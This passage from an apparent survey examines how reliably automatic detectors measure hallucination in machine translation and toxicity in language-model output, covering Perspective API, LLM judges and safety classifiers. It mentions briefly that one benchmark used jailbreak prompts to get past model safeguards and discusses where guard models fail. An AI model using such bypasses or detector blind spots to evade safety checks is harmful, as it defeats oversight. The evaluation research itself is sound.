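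Some of HalOmi's examples show why no detector came near a perfect score. Log-probability gave a very poor score to the one-word translation of "Kemet" as "Kemet", which was correct but rare and short. It gave a good score to a Spanish translation that called Newt Gingrich a former president of the "Cámara de Representantes", where the English had only "House". Annotators marked "de Representantes" as hallucinated, but that label is debatable and the good score arguably right, since the House in question is the House of Representatives.

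### Natural and artificial errors

Natural hallucinations were rare, so many earlier researchers produced hallucinations artificially by corrupting the source text or disturbing the translation system. Detectors that work well on these may work less well on natural ones. An earlier rule, designed for text unlike the training data, flagged a translation if it shared less than 1% of its character sequences with the reference. Guerreiro and colleagues found that it flagged only two of their 1.3 million translations.

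They also tested a detector trained to spot words that another model had swapped into good translations. Most of the translations it flagged were correct, and it was among the worst at finding hallucinations. Its training data probably contained nothing as bad as a natural hallucination, because the altered sentences were still close to good translations. It may also have learned to flag harmless synonyms.

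Dale and colleagues compared detectors on natural translations and on translations from a deliberately disturbed system. They concluded that results from the disturbed system would probably not carry over to natural translations. Artificial errors are still useful for checking that a detector works at all, but they are a poor basis for choosing between detectors.

### Translations by large language models

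The translation systems behind these collections are now old. In 2025, Wu and colleagues ran leading large language models on earlier hallucination test sets, and the models almost never hallucinated. Those sets contained sentences that had caused trouble for older systems, so the result doesn't mean the problem had gone away.

Wu and colleagues built a harder set, HalloMTBench. Four language models translated about 4 million English sentences into 11 languages, producing 16 million translations. Three LLM judges screened these, and professional linguists reviewed any translation that at least two judges flagged. The linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations. Wu and colleagues then had 17 models translate the source sentences that had led to these hallucinations. Hallucination rates ranged from 33% for GPT-4o-mini to 84% for Seed-X-PPO, a 7-billion-parameter translation model.

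These rates come from sentences chosen because a model had already failed on them. The 5,435 confirmed cases are only about 0.03% of the 16 million translations, roughly a thousandth of the lowest rate on the benchmark. The true share is higher if the judges missed any hallucinations, but nobody read the translations they passed, so the number missed is unknown. HalloMTBench can compare models on difficult sentences, but it doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use. It may also go out of date as its predecessors did, since the four models whose failures it uses date from 2024 and 2025.

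The judges also supplied the hallucination labels for the 17 models, so their accuracy matters. Wu and colleagues report that the judges agreed with the linguists on 93.7% of invented additions and on at least 99.8% of the other types. But the researchers measured this on the 5,435 confirmed hallucinations, all of which the same judges had already flagged, so high agreement was almost guaranteed. The figures show that the judges were consistent, but not how many hallucinations they missed or how often they flagged good translations.

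Suppose the judges catch 95% of the hallucinations in a new set of translations but also flag 10% of the sound ones. If a model hallucinates on 30% of the sentences, its measured rate will be 35.5%. To find the false-positive rate, linguists would have to label some translations the judges had not flagged.

### When the judge is one of the models being tested

A model that judges its own output may share the mistake it is supposed to catch. In HalloMTBench, all three judges were also among the 17 models tested. Two of them, Claude-3.7-Sonnet and GPT-4o, had the second- and third-lowest hallucination rates, both just under 34%. They may be good translators, but judging their own output could also have lowered their rates. A translation counted as hallucinated only if at least two judges flagged it, so if a judge approved its own error, both of the others would have to catch it.

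Valjakka and colleagues' data allow a small check of whether models miss more hallucinations when judging their own answers. With the factual-correctness instructions, Llama-3-8B missed 63% of the hallucinations in its own answers, compared with 51% in Gemma-2-9B's and 76% in Mistral-7B's. Gemma-2-9B missed 33% in its own, compared with 28% in Llama-3-8B's and 40% in Mistral-7B's. Both judges therefore missed the largest share in Mistral-7B's answers, not their own. This doesn't rule out a bias, because the check covers only two small judge models and the answers differ in length and difficulty. Valjakka and colleagues did not rely on cases where a model judged its own answers for their main conclusions.

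Models from one family can also fill several roles in the same benchmark. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how models answer questions about medical images. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote a reference explanation for each question, covering what the image shows, the relevant medical knowledge and the reasoning that connects them. Qwen3.5-27B filtered these explanations, then labelled the tested models' explanations as hallucinated or not by comparing them with the references. Seven of the 11 tested models were also Qwen models.

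The results show no obvious favouritism towards the Qwen models. Google's Gemini-3-Flash had the lowest average hallucination rate for describing images, at 26%, while the Qwen models' rates ranged from 42% to 66%. The reference explanations are a bigger concern, because the filter checked only that each one had the right format and supported the known answer, not that it described the image accurately. If Qwen3.5-Plus misdescribed a scan but still reached the right diagnosis, a model that described the scan correctly could receive a hallucination label. A doctor could estimate how often that happens by looking at a sample of the scans.

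## Do toxicity detectors work on text written by models?

Detectors trained on online comments detect much of the toxicity in text written by language models, and they can usually show which of two models is more toxic when the difference is large. They are less reliable on individual texts. They often flag harmless text that contains swearing or mentions a minority group, and they miss politely worded abuse. As models become less toxic, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. Most published results come from one detector, Perspective API, which closes on 31 December 2026. Researchers have tested its likely replacements mainly on text written by people, or against a much broader standard than toxicity.

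### How the detectors are built

The simplest toxicity detector is a word list, which flags any text that contains a listed slur or swear word. Anyone can see why it flagged a text, and a list is easy to write for a language that has no trained classifier. But it flags friendly swearing as well as attacks, and it misses insults made of ordinary words.

Perspective and many similar detectors are classifiers that learn from online comments with human ratings. Welbl and colleagues built one from Civil Comments, using the share of raters who had called each comment toxic as the target. Training adjusts such a classifier to reduce

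loss = −[s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)]

where s is the share of raters and p is the classifier's score. Suppose 3 of 10 raters called a comment toxic, so s is 0.3. A score of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.93, while a score of 0.3 gives 0.61, the lowest possible. The classifier therefore learns to predict how many raters would object, not just whether most would.

A toxicity detector scores text from its wording alone. If "gay" appeared mostly in abusive comments in the training data, the word will tend to raise the score of a harmless sentence.

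According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation doesn't mention. This matters more for chatbots than for comments. Many comments are shorter than that, but a chatbot's answer can run to thousands of characters, and an insult in its last paragraph would not affect the score.

Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on three comment datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

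LLM judges work here as they do for hallucination, with a definition of toxicity in their instructions. They need no rated comments.

Safety classifiers, or guard models, are usually language models that developers have trained further to check chatbots. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes several, including Llama Guard 3, which labels a prompt or response as safe or unsafe and names the categories it violates. Another, WildGuard, separately labels whether a request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Safety classifiers are the only one of the four kinds of detector designed for model output, but they look for unsafe content in general, which includes more than toxicity.

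### Twenty-five continuations per prompt

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) created *RealToxicityPrompts*, the best-known test of how readily a model produces toxic text. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of these prompts counted as toxic because they scored at least 0.5 on their own.

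A model continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scores the continuations. Two measures summarize the scores:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

The models that Gehman and colleagues tested simply continued text and had no training in refusing requests.

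| Model | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 60% | 0.78 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 48% | 0.75 | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 50% | 0.75 | 87% |

Both measures depend on the worst of 25 continuations, so they magnify a detector's false alarms. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but the detector wrongly flags 2% of its continuations. If the errors are independent, the chance that a prompt gets no flags is 0.98²⁵, or about 0.60. The model's toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one flag, would then be about 40%. Even a false-positive rate of 0.5% would give a toxicity probability of about 12%.

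Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A prompt about a gay couple will lead to many continuations that mention gay people, and a detector that reacts to the word "gay" may flag most of them. The same error rate could therefore produce a toxicity probability (the share of prompts with at least one flagged continuation) anywhere from 2%, if the false alarms fell on as few prompts as possible, to 50%, if no prompt had more than one. HELM, a later benchmark of many language models, uses the share of all continuations flagged as its main toxicity measure, which would be 2% in every case.

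Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement on two small samples. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2, and the correlation between their judgements and its scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. These figures don't show how many of the disagreements were false alarms, which matter most when a metric counts even a single flag among 25 texts.

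Blocking a list of slurs and swear words reduced GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 48% to 43%. GPT-2 could evidently produce text that scored as toxic without those words.

### Fewer toxic outputs, less reliable flags

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues ran the same test on a model that they had made progressively less toxic, then asked people whether the improvement was real. The model had 1.4 billion parameters and learned from C4, a large collection of web text. They tried three methods, alone and in combination:

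- To filter the training data, they removed documents with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents.
- To filter the outputs, they generated up to four continuations and kept the first that scored below 0.01 on their own classifier. If none did, they kept the one with the lowest score.
- To steer the model, they used PPLM, a method that adjusts a model's internal calculations as it writes, to make toxic text less likely.

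The table gives the toxicity probability for some of these settings, with the strictest threshold for the training data.

| Setting | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 87% | 44% |
| Filtered training data | 41% | 17% |
| Filtered outputs | 31% | 5% |
| Filtered training data and outputs | 8% | 1% |
| Both filters and steering | 8% | 1% |

The human check used 300 continuations per setting. The sample included extra continuations with high Perspective scores, and the ratings were weighted to correct for this. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each continuation on whether it added to the toxicity of its prompt. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was about 0.49, so the label on any single continuation is uncertain, but an average over hundreds of ratings is steadier.

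Filtering lowered the average human toxicity rating and the average Perspective score together, and the settings ranked in nearly the same order on both. But high scores on individual continuations became much less reliable. After strong filtering, most continuations that scored above 0.75 were false positives, and many of these merely mentioned an identity group. In the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2% of continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

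Precision drops as toxic outputs become rarer, even if the detector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 90% when 10% of outputs are toxic, but only 7% when 0.1% are. Filtering probably lowered precision further, because it removed the toxic text that classifiers detect most easily. The outputs that still scored high were more likely to be ones that Perspective had misclassified.

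Welbl and colleagues emphasized the false positives, and doubted that people would find the text less toxic if automatic scores were pushed even lower. The agreement between the averages supports a more favourable view of Perspective. A researcher could have used the average score to tell whether a filter had made this model much less toxic. But a developer who used Perspective to delete toxic outputs from the most heavily filtered version would have deleted mostly harmless ones.

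Part of the error came from the test itself, because a continuation that stops after 20 tokens can end in the middle of a word, and a harmless word that begins with "ass" can then look like an insult. Welbl and colleagues gave their raters longer texts without incomplete sentences, and found that Perspective tended to agree with people more on longer texts.

Filtering also made models worse at predicting text. The model with the strictest data filter did about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its predictions got worse for all kinds of text, but most of all for text about marginalized groups and tweets in African American English. Filtering can therefore lower a model's toxicity score while making it worse at writing about, or for, some of the people the filter was meant to protect.

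### Swearing in later models

Researchers have since tested detectors on more capable models. For *HateBench* (2025), Shen, Wu and colleagues asked six language models for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 identity groups. They sent some requests with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Three of the researchers labelled the responses for hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity. The team dropped 3,178 refusals and kept 7,838 texts, of which 3,641 were hateful.

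Alpha was 0.846, far higher than the 0.49 in Welbl and colleagues' study. The requests openly asked for praise or abuse, which probably left fewer unclear cases than ordinary web text would. The table gives F1, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, for four of the eight detectors. TweetHate is a classifier trained on tweets. The human-written texts come from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

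| Detector | All six models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| Detoxify (original version) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |

All eight detectors did better on the model-written texts than on the human-written ones, even though most were trained on human writing. Toxicity doesn't seem to be hard to detect just because a model wrote the text.

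GPT-4 was the exception, apparently because of swearing. 53% of its harmless texts contained swearing, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly classified 82% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts as harmless, but only 46% of GPT-4's. TweetHate did almost equally well on both.

Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors become less effective on newer models. But this comparison of two OpenAI models, both now old, is weak evidence for a trend, and a newer model that swears less could be easier to check. The result better supports the claim that a change in a model's style can sharply reduce a detector's precision even when the model has not become more hateful.

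Leaving out the refusals may also have made the detectors look more accurate than they are. A refusal often mentions the group and the kind of abuse that the model declined to write. A detector that flags such refusals will raise many false alarms on a chatbot that reliably refuses abusive requests, but this test would not count those errors.

### Errors about particular groups

Good overall accuracy can hide serious errors about one group of people. Researchers often look for these by computing AUC within a group, using only texts that mention it. This can miss the very problem they are looking for. Suppose one text in ten mentions gay people, among toxic and harmless texts alike, and a detector gives these scores:

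| | Harmless text | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Does not mention gay people | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Mentions gay people | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Within each row, every toxic text scores above every harmless one, so both AUCs are 1. The overall AUC is 0.91. Yet with a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags every harmless text that mentions gay people. The problem appears only in a comparison of harmless texts that mention gay people with toxic texts that don't, where the AUC is 0.

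Shen and colleagues found that Perspective's F1 on model-written text ranged from 0.667 for texts about gay people to 0.933 for texts about Christians. On human-written text, Perspective did better on texts about gay people (0.804) than on texts about straight people (0.757), but on model-written text it did worse (0.667 versus 0.834). A subgroup test on online comments is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will treat the same groups in model output. Small differences mean little, though, because there were about 230 model-written texts per group.

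They also measured which words affected the scores most, by replacing one word at a time with a placeholder. "Gay" had the largest effect for Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate. Some influence from words that name a group is reasonable, since hate speech has to have a target, but this influence also helps explain why harmless mentions of a group receive high scores.

Dialect can cause similar errors. Welbl and colleagues prompted their model with tweets in African American English and with tweets in what they called White-aligned English. Based on Perspective's scores, the toxicity probability was 72% for the African American English prompts and 59% for the White-aligned ones. After the strictest data filtering, it was 22% and 14%. Human raters saw almost no difference between the two dialect groups. They rated 100 continuations per setting, and their average ratings were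 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering and 0.02 and 0.04 after it.

The two results are less contradictory than they look, although Welbl and colleagues presented the discrepancy as a limitation of automatic evaluation. If continuations are independent, toxicity probabilities of 72% and 59% mean that about 5.0% and 3.5% of individual continuations were flagged. The human averages had standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so they could not have revealed a difference of 1.5 percentage points. The tweets themselves provide better evidence of dialect bias, because classifiers flagged those in African American English more often, as earlier studies had also found.

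### Polite abuse and other languages

A detector that relies on offensive words will miss abuse that contains none. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 250 short examples to expose this weakness in Perspective. Eight of their ten categories covered abuse such as blackmail, stereotyping and sexual harassment, one covered harmless text that a detector might flag, and one was neutral. Perspective gave "We don't admit people from your race in this forum" a score of 0.36, but gave 0.67 to an amazed remark about a surfer that contained the mild expletive "freaking".

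At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective detected 5% of the toxic examples. It also flagged all 18 harmless examples that contained swear words. GPT-3, given a few labelled examples in its prompt, detected 52% of the toxic examples.

The 5% doesn't show how much implicit abuse Perspective misses in general, because Piedras and colleagues kept most of the abusive examples only because Perspective had given them low scores, and wrote the others after learning what it tended to miss. They also assigned the human scores themselves. On 1,000 examples from a separate hate speech collection, Perspective's F1 was 0.48 and GPT-3's was 0.52, a much smaller gap. Their own examples do prove that Perspective can pass a clear statement of exclusion and flag harmless excitement.

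Perspective's scores can also mean different things in different languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Bias*, scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and English machine translations of the same tweets. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Softer wording in the translations is unlikely to be the main reason, because Italian tweets kept nearly the same scores after translation. A moderator using the same threshold for both versions would have removed, on average, four times as many tweets in German as in translation.

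Perspective's scores show signs of a fault. Among tweets from German-speaking countries, ten values accounted for more than 10% of all scores. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites a Hindi term of abuse that scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97. Both findings concern text written by people, but the same bias could easily make a model look more toxic in German, or less toxic in Hindi, than it is.

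### An instrument that changed without notice

*Bye Bye Perspective API* found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter training data, and 50 to study online discussion. Another 83 compared it with other detectors, and 18 were critiques. The evaluations relied on the same text getting the same score from year to year, but Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update, and users could not keep an older version.

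In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the text in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and compared the results with the original scores from 2020. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. They report a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts, but the counts in their table, 21,744 and 11,676, give 46%. Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored 0.75 or more, only about 5,000 still did.

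Rescoring shows that Perspective changed, but not whether it got better or worse. Lower scores could be an improvement if the earlier version had raised too many false alarms, and only human labels on the affected prompts could settle that. Either way, comparing a new model's scores with older published ones could make an update to Perspective look like progress in making models less toxic.

Published rankings changed in this way when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM with the updated detector. The share of flagged outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 ranks changed as a result. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, with first being the least toxic, because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models stayed near the top. Rank therefore exaggerated some very small differences between models, but the large differences remained after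 the update.

Rescoring only the outputs creates a different error. If the prompts keep their 2020 labels, the "toxic" group will contain thousands of prompts that the newer version scores as harmless, so models will look less toxic on that group than they would if the prompts were rescored too. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their outputs with the date of scoring, and to rescore old outputs before comparing them with new ones.

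Using Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting model can also hide Perspective's mistakes. Welbl and colleagues used it for both, choosing it for the filter because it matched their automatic evaluation most closely. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless writing about gay people, the filter will remove much of that writing, the new model will produce less of it, and the model's toxicity score will improve. Only an independent check, such as Welbl and colleagues' human ratings, could expose the mistake.

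Researchers still graded models with Perspective in 2026, but not always with the original measures. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, describe toxicity probability as a model's average score and expected maximum toxicity as the highest score it could reach. For Gemma 7B on toxic prompts, they report a toxicity probability of 98.41% and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84. An average can't be higher than the maximum, so at least one figure must have been calculated using a different definition. Readers can't safely compare these numbers with those from 2020, even though the measures have the same names.

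Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will run until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to use Perspective to score a new model's output or check an old score. *Bye Bye Perspective API* preserves a record by releasing Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which will let developers compare a new detector with Perspective on those texts. The release contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets.

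### Language models as toxicity judges

Some users are already moving to general-purpose language models. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, advised users of its Perspective plugin to switch to its language-model tools. But most of the evidence that such models detect toxicity well is based on text written by people.

Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues' *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) used Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, to label chat messages from the streaming site Twitch, with the previous ten seconds of chat as context. Three people then labelled 100 of the messages without seeing Phi-4's labels. Phi-4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (average kappa of 0.53 and 0.55, respectively), although 100 messages are too few to show a small difference. Phi-4 had called half of these messages toxic, compared with 2.4% of the full collection, so its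 precision on ordinary chat could be much lower than in the sample.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared several detectors on social media posts about AI. GPT-5.4-mini agreed most closely with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.72. The difference from Phi-4's 0.53 may come from the posts, the definition or the labelers as much as from the model.

*Something Just Like TRuST* included text from ToxiGen, a collection that GPT-3 generated. ToxiGen's original labels were unreliable because they were based on the assumption that a toxic prompt always produces toxic text. Six students therefore relabelled a sample, along with posts from four other collections. Their alpha for toxicity was 0.56. The table gives results on the 982 test examples, 47% of which were toxic.

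| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| o4-mini | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the same collection | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Perspective did no better than guessing. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about three quarters of both the harmless and the toxic examples. The threshold of 0.20 had performed best on a separate set of examples, so a careless choice of threshold doesn't explain the result. Perspective's F1 was much higher in Shen and colleagues' test, where the models had responded to plain requests for praise or abuse, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on how difficult the text is to classify.

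The language models were clearly better than Perspective on this collection, but they still raised many false alarms. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its recall from 0.85 to 0.71 and barely improved its precision. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, had the highest accuracy, but it was trained on examples labeled by the same students, an advantage it would lose on a different kind of text.

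### Safety classifiers and rare failures

Developers of safety classifiers test them on chatbot responses, but usually on the same few collections. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) used six English collections with 12,347 responses, plus 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages. Five of the English collections (HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest-Response and WildGuardTest) also make up the response tests in *ConsisGuard* (2026). All five date from 2023 or 2024, so their responses come from models of that period or earlier. *GLiGuard* (2026) also uses HarmBench and WildGuardTest, to test whether it can recognize harmful requests.

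Reusing collections makes classifiers easier to compare, but developers can end up tuning their systems to those collections. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that choosing a separate threshold for each collection raised F1 by about three points. The paper uses one rule for all collections instead, because there is no way to tell which collection a request resembles when a classifier is in service.

Unsafe responses are also far more common in these tests than in ordinary use. They make up about half or more of four of the six English collections, and about 17% of the other two. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, tested classifiers on responses that were much less often harmful. They collected 41,944 responses from seven open models and labelled each by whether it complied with a malicious request. Only 3.7% did,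 although about half of the prompts were labelled malicious. A classifier that recognizes harmful requests may therefore do little to identify harmful responses.

The table shows how two widely used classifiers performed on the 6,998 test responses before any further training. The false-positive rates are calculated from the reported precision and recall. The last column shows what precision would be if half of the responses were harmful and the error rates stayed the same.

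| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision with 3.6% harmful | Precision with 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 45% | 7.8% | 17% | 85% |
| WildGuard | 74% | 2.7% | 50% | 96% |

Half of WildGuard's flags in this collection were wrong, as were more than four fifths of Llama Guard 3's, though both classifiers would seem to raise few false alarms on a balanced test. Some of these errors come from differing definitions, since neither classifier had been trained on Mishra and colleagues' criterion. After training on their examples, Llama Guard 3 reached a precision of 75% and a recall of 88%.

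Even those figures depend on labels from another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two people checked 1,050 of its labels. The kappa between the two people was 0.66, while Gemini's kappa was 0.83 with the first person and 0.67 with the second. The reported agreement implies that the first person agreed with 138 of Gemini's 163 "harmful" labels and the second with only 94. Harmful responses were also about four times as common in the sample as in the full collection, so the agreement figures may not apply to the rest.

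Other human checks can look better because people review a proposed label, which is usually easier than choosing one without seeing it. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, two people reviewed 128 existing training labels and between them rejected only one. Even if all 128 were right, up to about 2% of the labels in the full collection could plausibly be wrong.

None of these tests measures toxicity alone. *SalamahBench* (2026) uses the classifiers Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard to grade responses in Arabic, and its categories include violent crime, privacy and intellectual property as well as hate speech. A developer who wants to replace Perspective with a safety classifier would need to use only the classifier's categories for abusive language. The developer would still need human toxicity labels on the model's own responses to check how well those categories match human judgments.

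Replacing Perspective with another company's service could also repeat the problem of unannounced updates. OpenAI's moderation service offers a name that always points to its latest model, so two studies that use the same name can end up using different models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* recommends using human labels where possible, using classifiers that researchers can download and keep at a fixed version, and publishing the settings and instructions of any LLM judge. These steps would let other researchers repeat a measurement years later, but they would not correct the mistakes a fixed classifier makes.

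## Do hallucination and toxicity occur together?

Hallucination and toxicity sometimes occur together, as when a translation system inserts an insult that has nothing to do with the source. But the most detailed evidence, a 2022 study of translations into 164 languages, suggests that hallucination explains only part of the toxicity in translations. In chat models, training that reduces one failure doesn't reliably reduce the other, although most of the relevant studies measured refusals or unsafe answers rather than toxic language.

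Hallucination and toxicity are linked only if toxicity is more common among hallucinated outputs than among the rest, and testing that requires both labels on the same outputs. Examples of outputs with both failures don't prove a link, because some will occur by chance. If 2% of outputs are hallucinated and 1% are toxic, about 2 in 10,000 will be both even if the two failures are unrelated.

### Toxic words that the source did not contain

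*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022; formally published December 2023) examines the same translations for signs of both hallucination and toxicity. The translation system, a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200, is now old, but the study is still unusual in covering both failures.

The study concerns added toxicity, which is toxicity in an output that was absent from the input. The team translated 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages, producing nearly 78 million translations. The sentences came from HolisticBias, a dataset made by filling templates with nouns and nearly 600 descriptions of people, as in "I am a disabled parent."

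The detector was a list of toxic words for each language, taken from *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the project that produced NLLB-200. It flagged any translation that contained a listed word as a separate word. None of the English sentences contained a listed word, so every flag in a translation counted as added toxicity. However, some of the English templates say that the speaker hates the group in question, which many readers would already find demeaning, so the study measured added toxic words rather than added hostility in general.

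Added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5% by language. It averaged 0.36% and was below 1% in all but 13 languages. The maximum was 5% partly because the team excluded languages with higher rates, whose word lists it considered faulty. Rates also varied with the description, at 3.0% for nonsense words, 1.5% for terms about sexual orientation and 0.4% for terms about ability.

Costa-jussà and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a toxic word can enter a translation:

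- **Hallucination.** The French translation of "I love being chubby" contained "chatte", which can mean a female cat but is also a vulgar sexual term. Nothing in the English corresponds to it.
- **Mistranslation.** In the Catalan translation of "I'm a gangly child", the word for "gangly" came out as "malparit", which means "bastard".

A mistranslation can also be close in meaning to the source but much more offensive. For example, the system sometimes translated "queer" into Spanish as a slur for gay men. A detector that checks for content unrelated to the source would be unlikely to flag that translation.

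### How much of the toxicity comes from hallucination?

The team used source contribution to separate the two causes. Source contribution measures how much an output word depends on the source sentence, and they treated a word with a source contribution below 40% as much more likely to be hallucinated. The table covers output words that the system matched to the description in the source, such as "chubby" or "gangly".

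| | Toxic words | Non-toxic words |
|---|---|---|
| Average source contribution | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| Share above the 40% cut-off | 45.6% | 54.8% |
| Share at or below the cut-off | 54.4% | 45.2% |

Because 45.6% of the toxic words were above the cut-off, Costa-jussà and colleagues conclude that many came from mistranslation and that hallucination may explain others. The general conclusion is reasonable, but these percentages don't measure how much toxicity each cause produced, because nobody labelled the words as hallucinated or not. If every word below the cut-off were a hallucination, 45.2% of the non-toxic words would be hallucinations too, which is implausible for a working translation system. The cut-off is also very close to the average for both groups, and the team chose it because toxicity was especially high below it, which tends to exaggerate the difference between the groups.

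The figures do show a modest association. Words below the cut-off were about 1.4 times as likely to be toxic as words above it. If both groups had been toxic at the lower rate, there would have been about 17% fewer toxic words, far less than the 54.4% of toxic words that lay below the cut-off. Hallucination may not explain all of that 17%, since an unfamiliar description could both lower source contribution and lead to a bad word choice.

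According to the paper's summary, source contribution correlates significantly with toxicity in 84% of languages. That figure comes from a test that checked only for a difference, in either direction, between the median source contribution of toxic and non-toxic translations. In a more direct test, low source contribution was significantly more common among toxic translations in 59% of the languages with any toxicity. With hundreds of thousands of sentences per language, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Languages with lower average source contribution did not have noticeably more toxicity (r = 0.02).

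The team also checked whether the translation of a description changed when only the noun beside it changed. They measured this with Gini impurity, which is 0 if the description gets the same translation every time and approaches 1 as the translations become more varied:

impurity = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of cases in which the system chose the i-th translation. An impurity above 0.9 requires at least 11 different translations across the 30 nouns. Among translations with impurity that high and source contribution below 40%, 0.60% had a toxic word matched to the description, compared with 0.30% overall. Flagging all of these translations would catch 22.3% of the toxic ones, but more than 99% of the flags would be wrong. Costa-jussà and colleagues present this combination of high impurity and low source contribution as a clue to what causes toxicity rather than as a way to detect it.

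### How accurate were the word lists?

Native speakers checked every flagged translation in eight output languages. Annotators also looked for missed toxicity in samples of unflagged translations.

| Output language | Flagged translations | Share of flags that were wrong | Unflagged translations checked | Toxic ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 158 | 0% | 279 | 0 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 49 | 59.2% | 280 | 0 |
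| Chinese (Traditional) | 0 | – | 280 | 2 |
| French | 898 | 0.1% | 276 | 8 |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0% | 271 | 0 |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 35.8% | 273 | 0 |
| Basque | 4,802 | 0.9% | 279 | 7 |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 5.9% | 255 | 0 |

The third column, which the paper calls the "false positive rate", is the share of flags that were wrong, or one minus precision. For Simplified Chinese, 29 of the 49 flags were wrong, so precision was only 41%. But those 29 errors came from more than 470,000 translations, so the false-positive rate in the usual sense was about 0.006%.

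The list may miss most toxic translations, even though few unflagged translations are toxic. In French, annotators found that 8 of 276 unflagged translations (2.9%) were toxic. If that rate held for all 472,093 unflagged French translations, the list would have missed about 13,700 toxic translations and caught 897, a recall of about 6%. The true rate of added toxicity would then be about 3% instead of 0.2%. The same calculation for Basque gives a recall of about 29%.

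These are illustrations, because the samples were not random. The team drew them from the kinds of sentence most likely to produce toxic translations, so the miss rate across all sentences is probably lower and recall higher. But annotators counted a missed toxic word only if it was a variant of a listed word, such as its plural, and ignored all others, which makes recall look too high. The real recall is therefore unknown.

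Finding no misses in a sample isn't strong evidence of high recall either. Even with a random sample, 0 misses in 279 Catalan translations would be compatible with a miss rate of about 1%. That rate would mean thousands of missed translations, compared with 158 caught.

The lists were also much less precise on ordinary text. When the team translated FLORES-200, a collection of Wikipedia sentences, 19 of the 23 flags in Kinyarwanda and all 9 in Western Persian were wrong. Across all eight languages, the native speakers confirmed only five toxic translations. Most of the flags were harmless uses of listed words because toxic words were so rare in these translations.

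### Toxic hallucinations copied from training data

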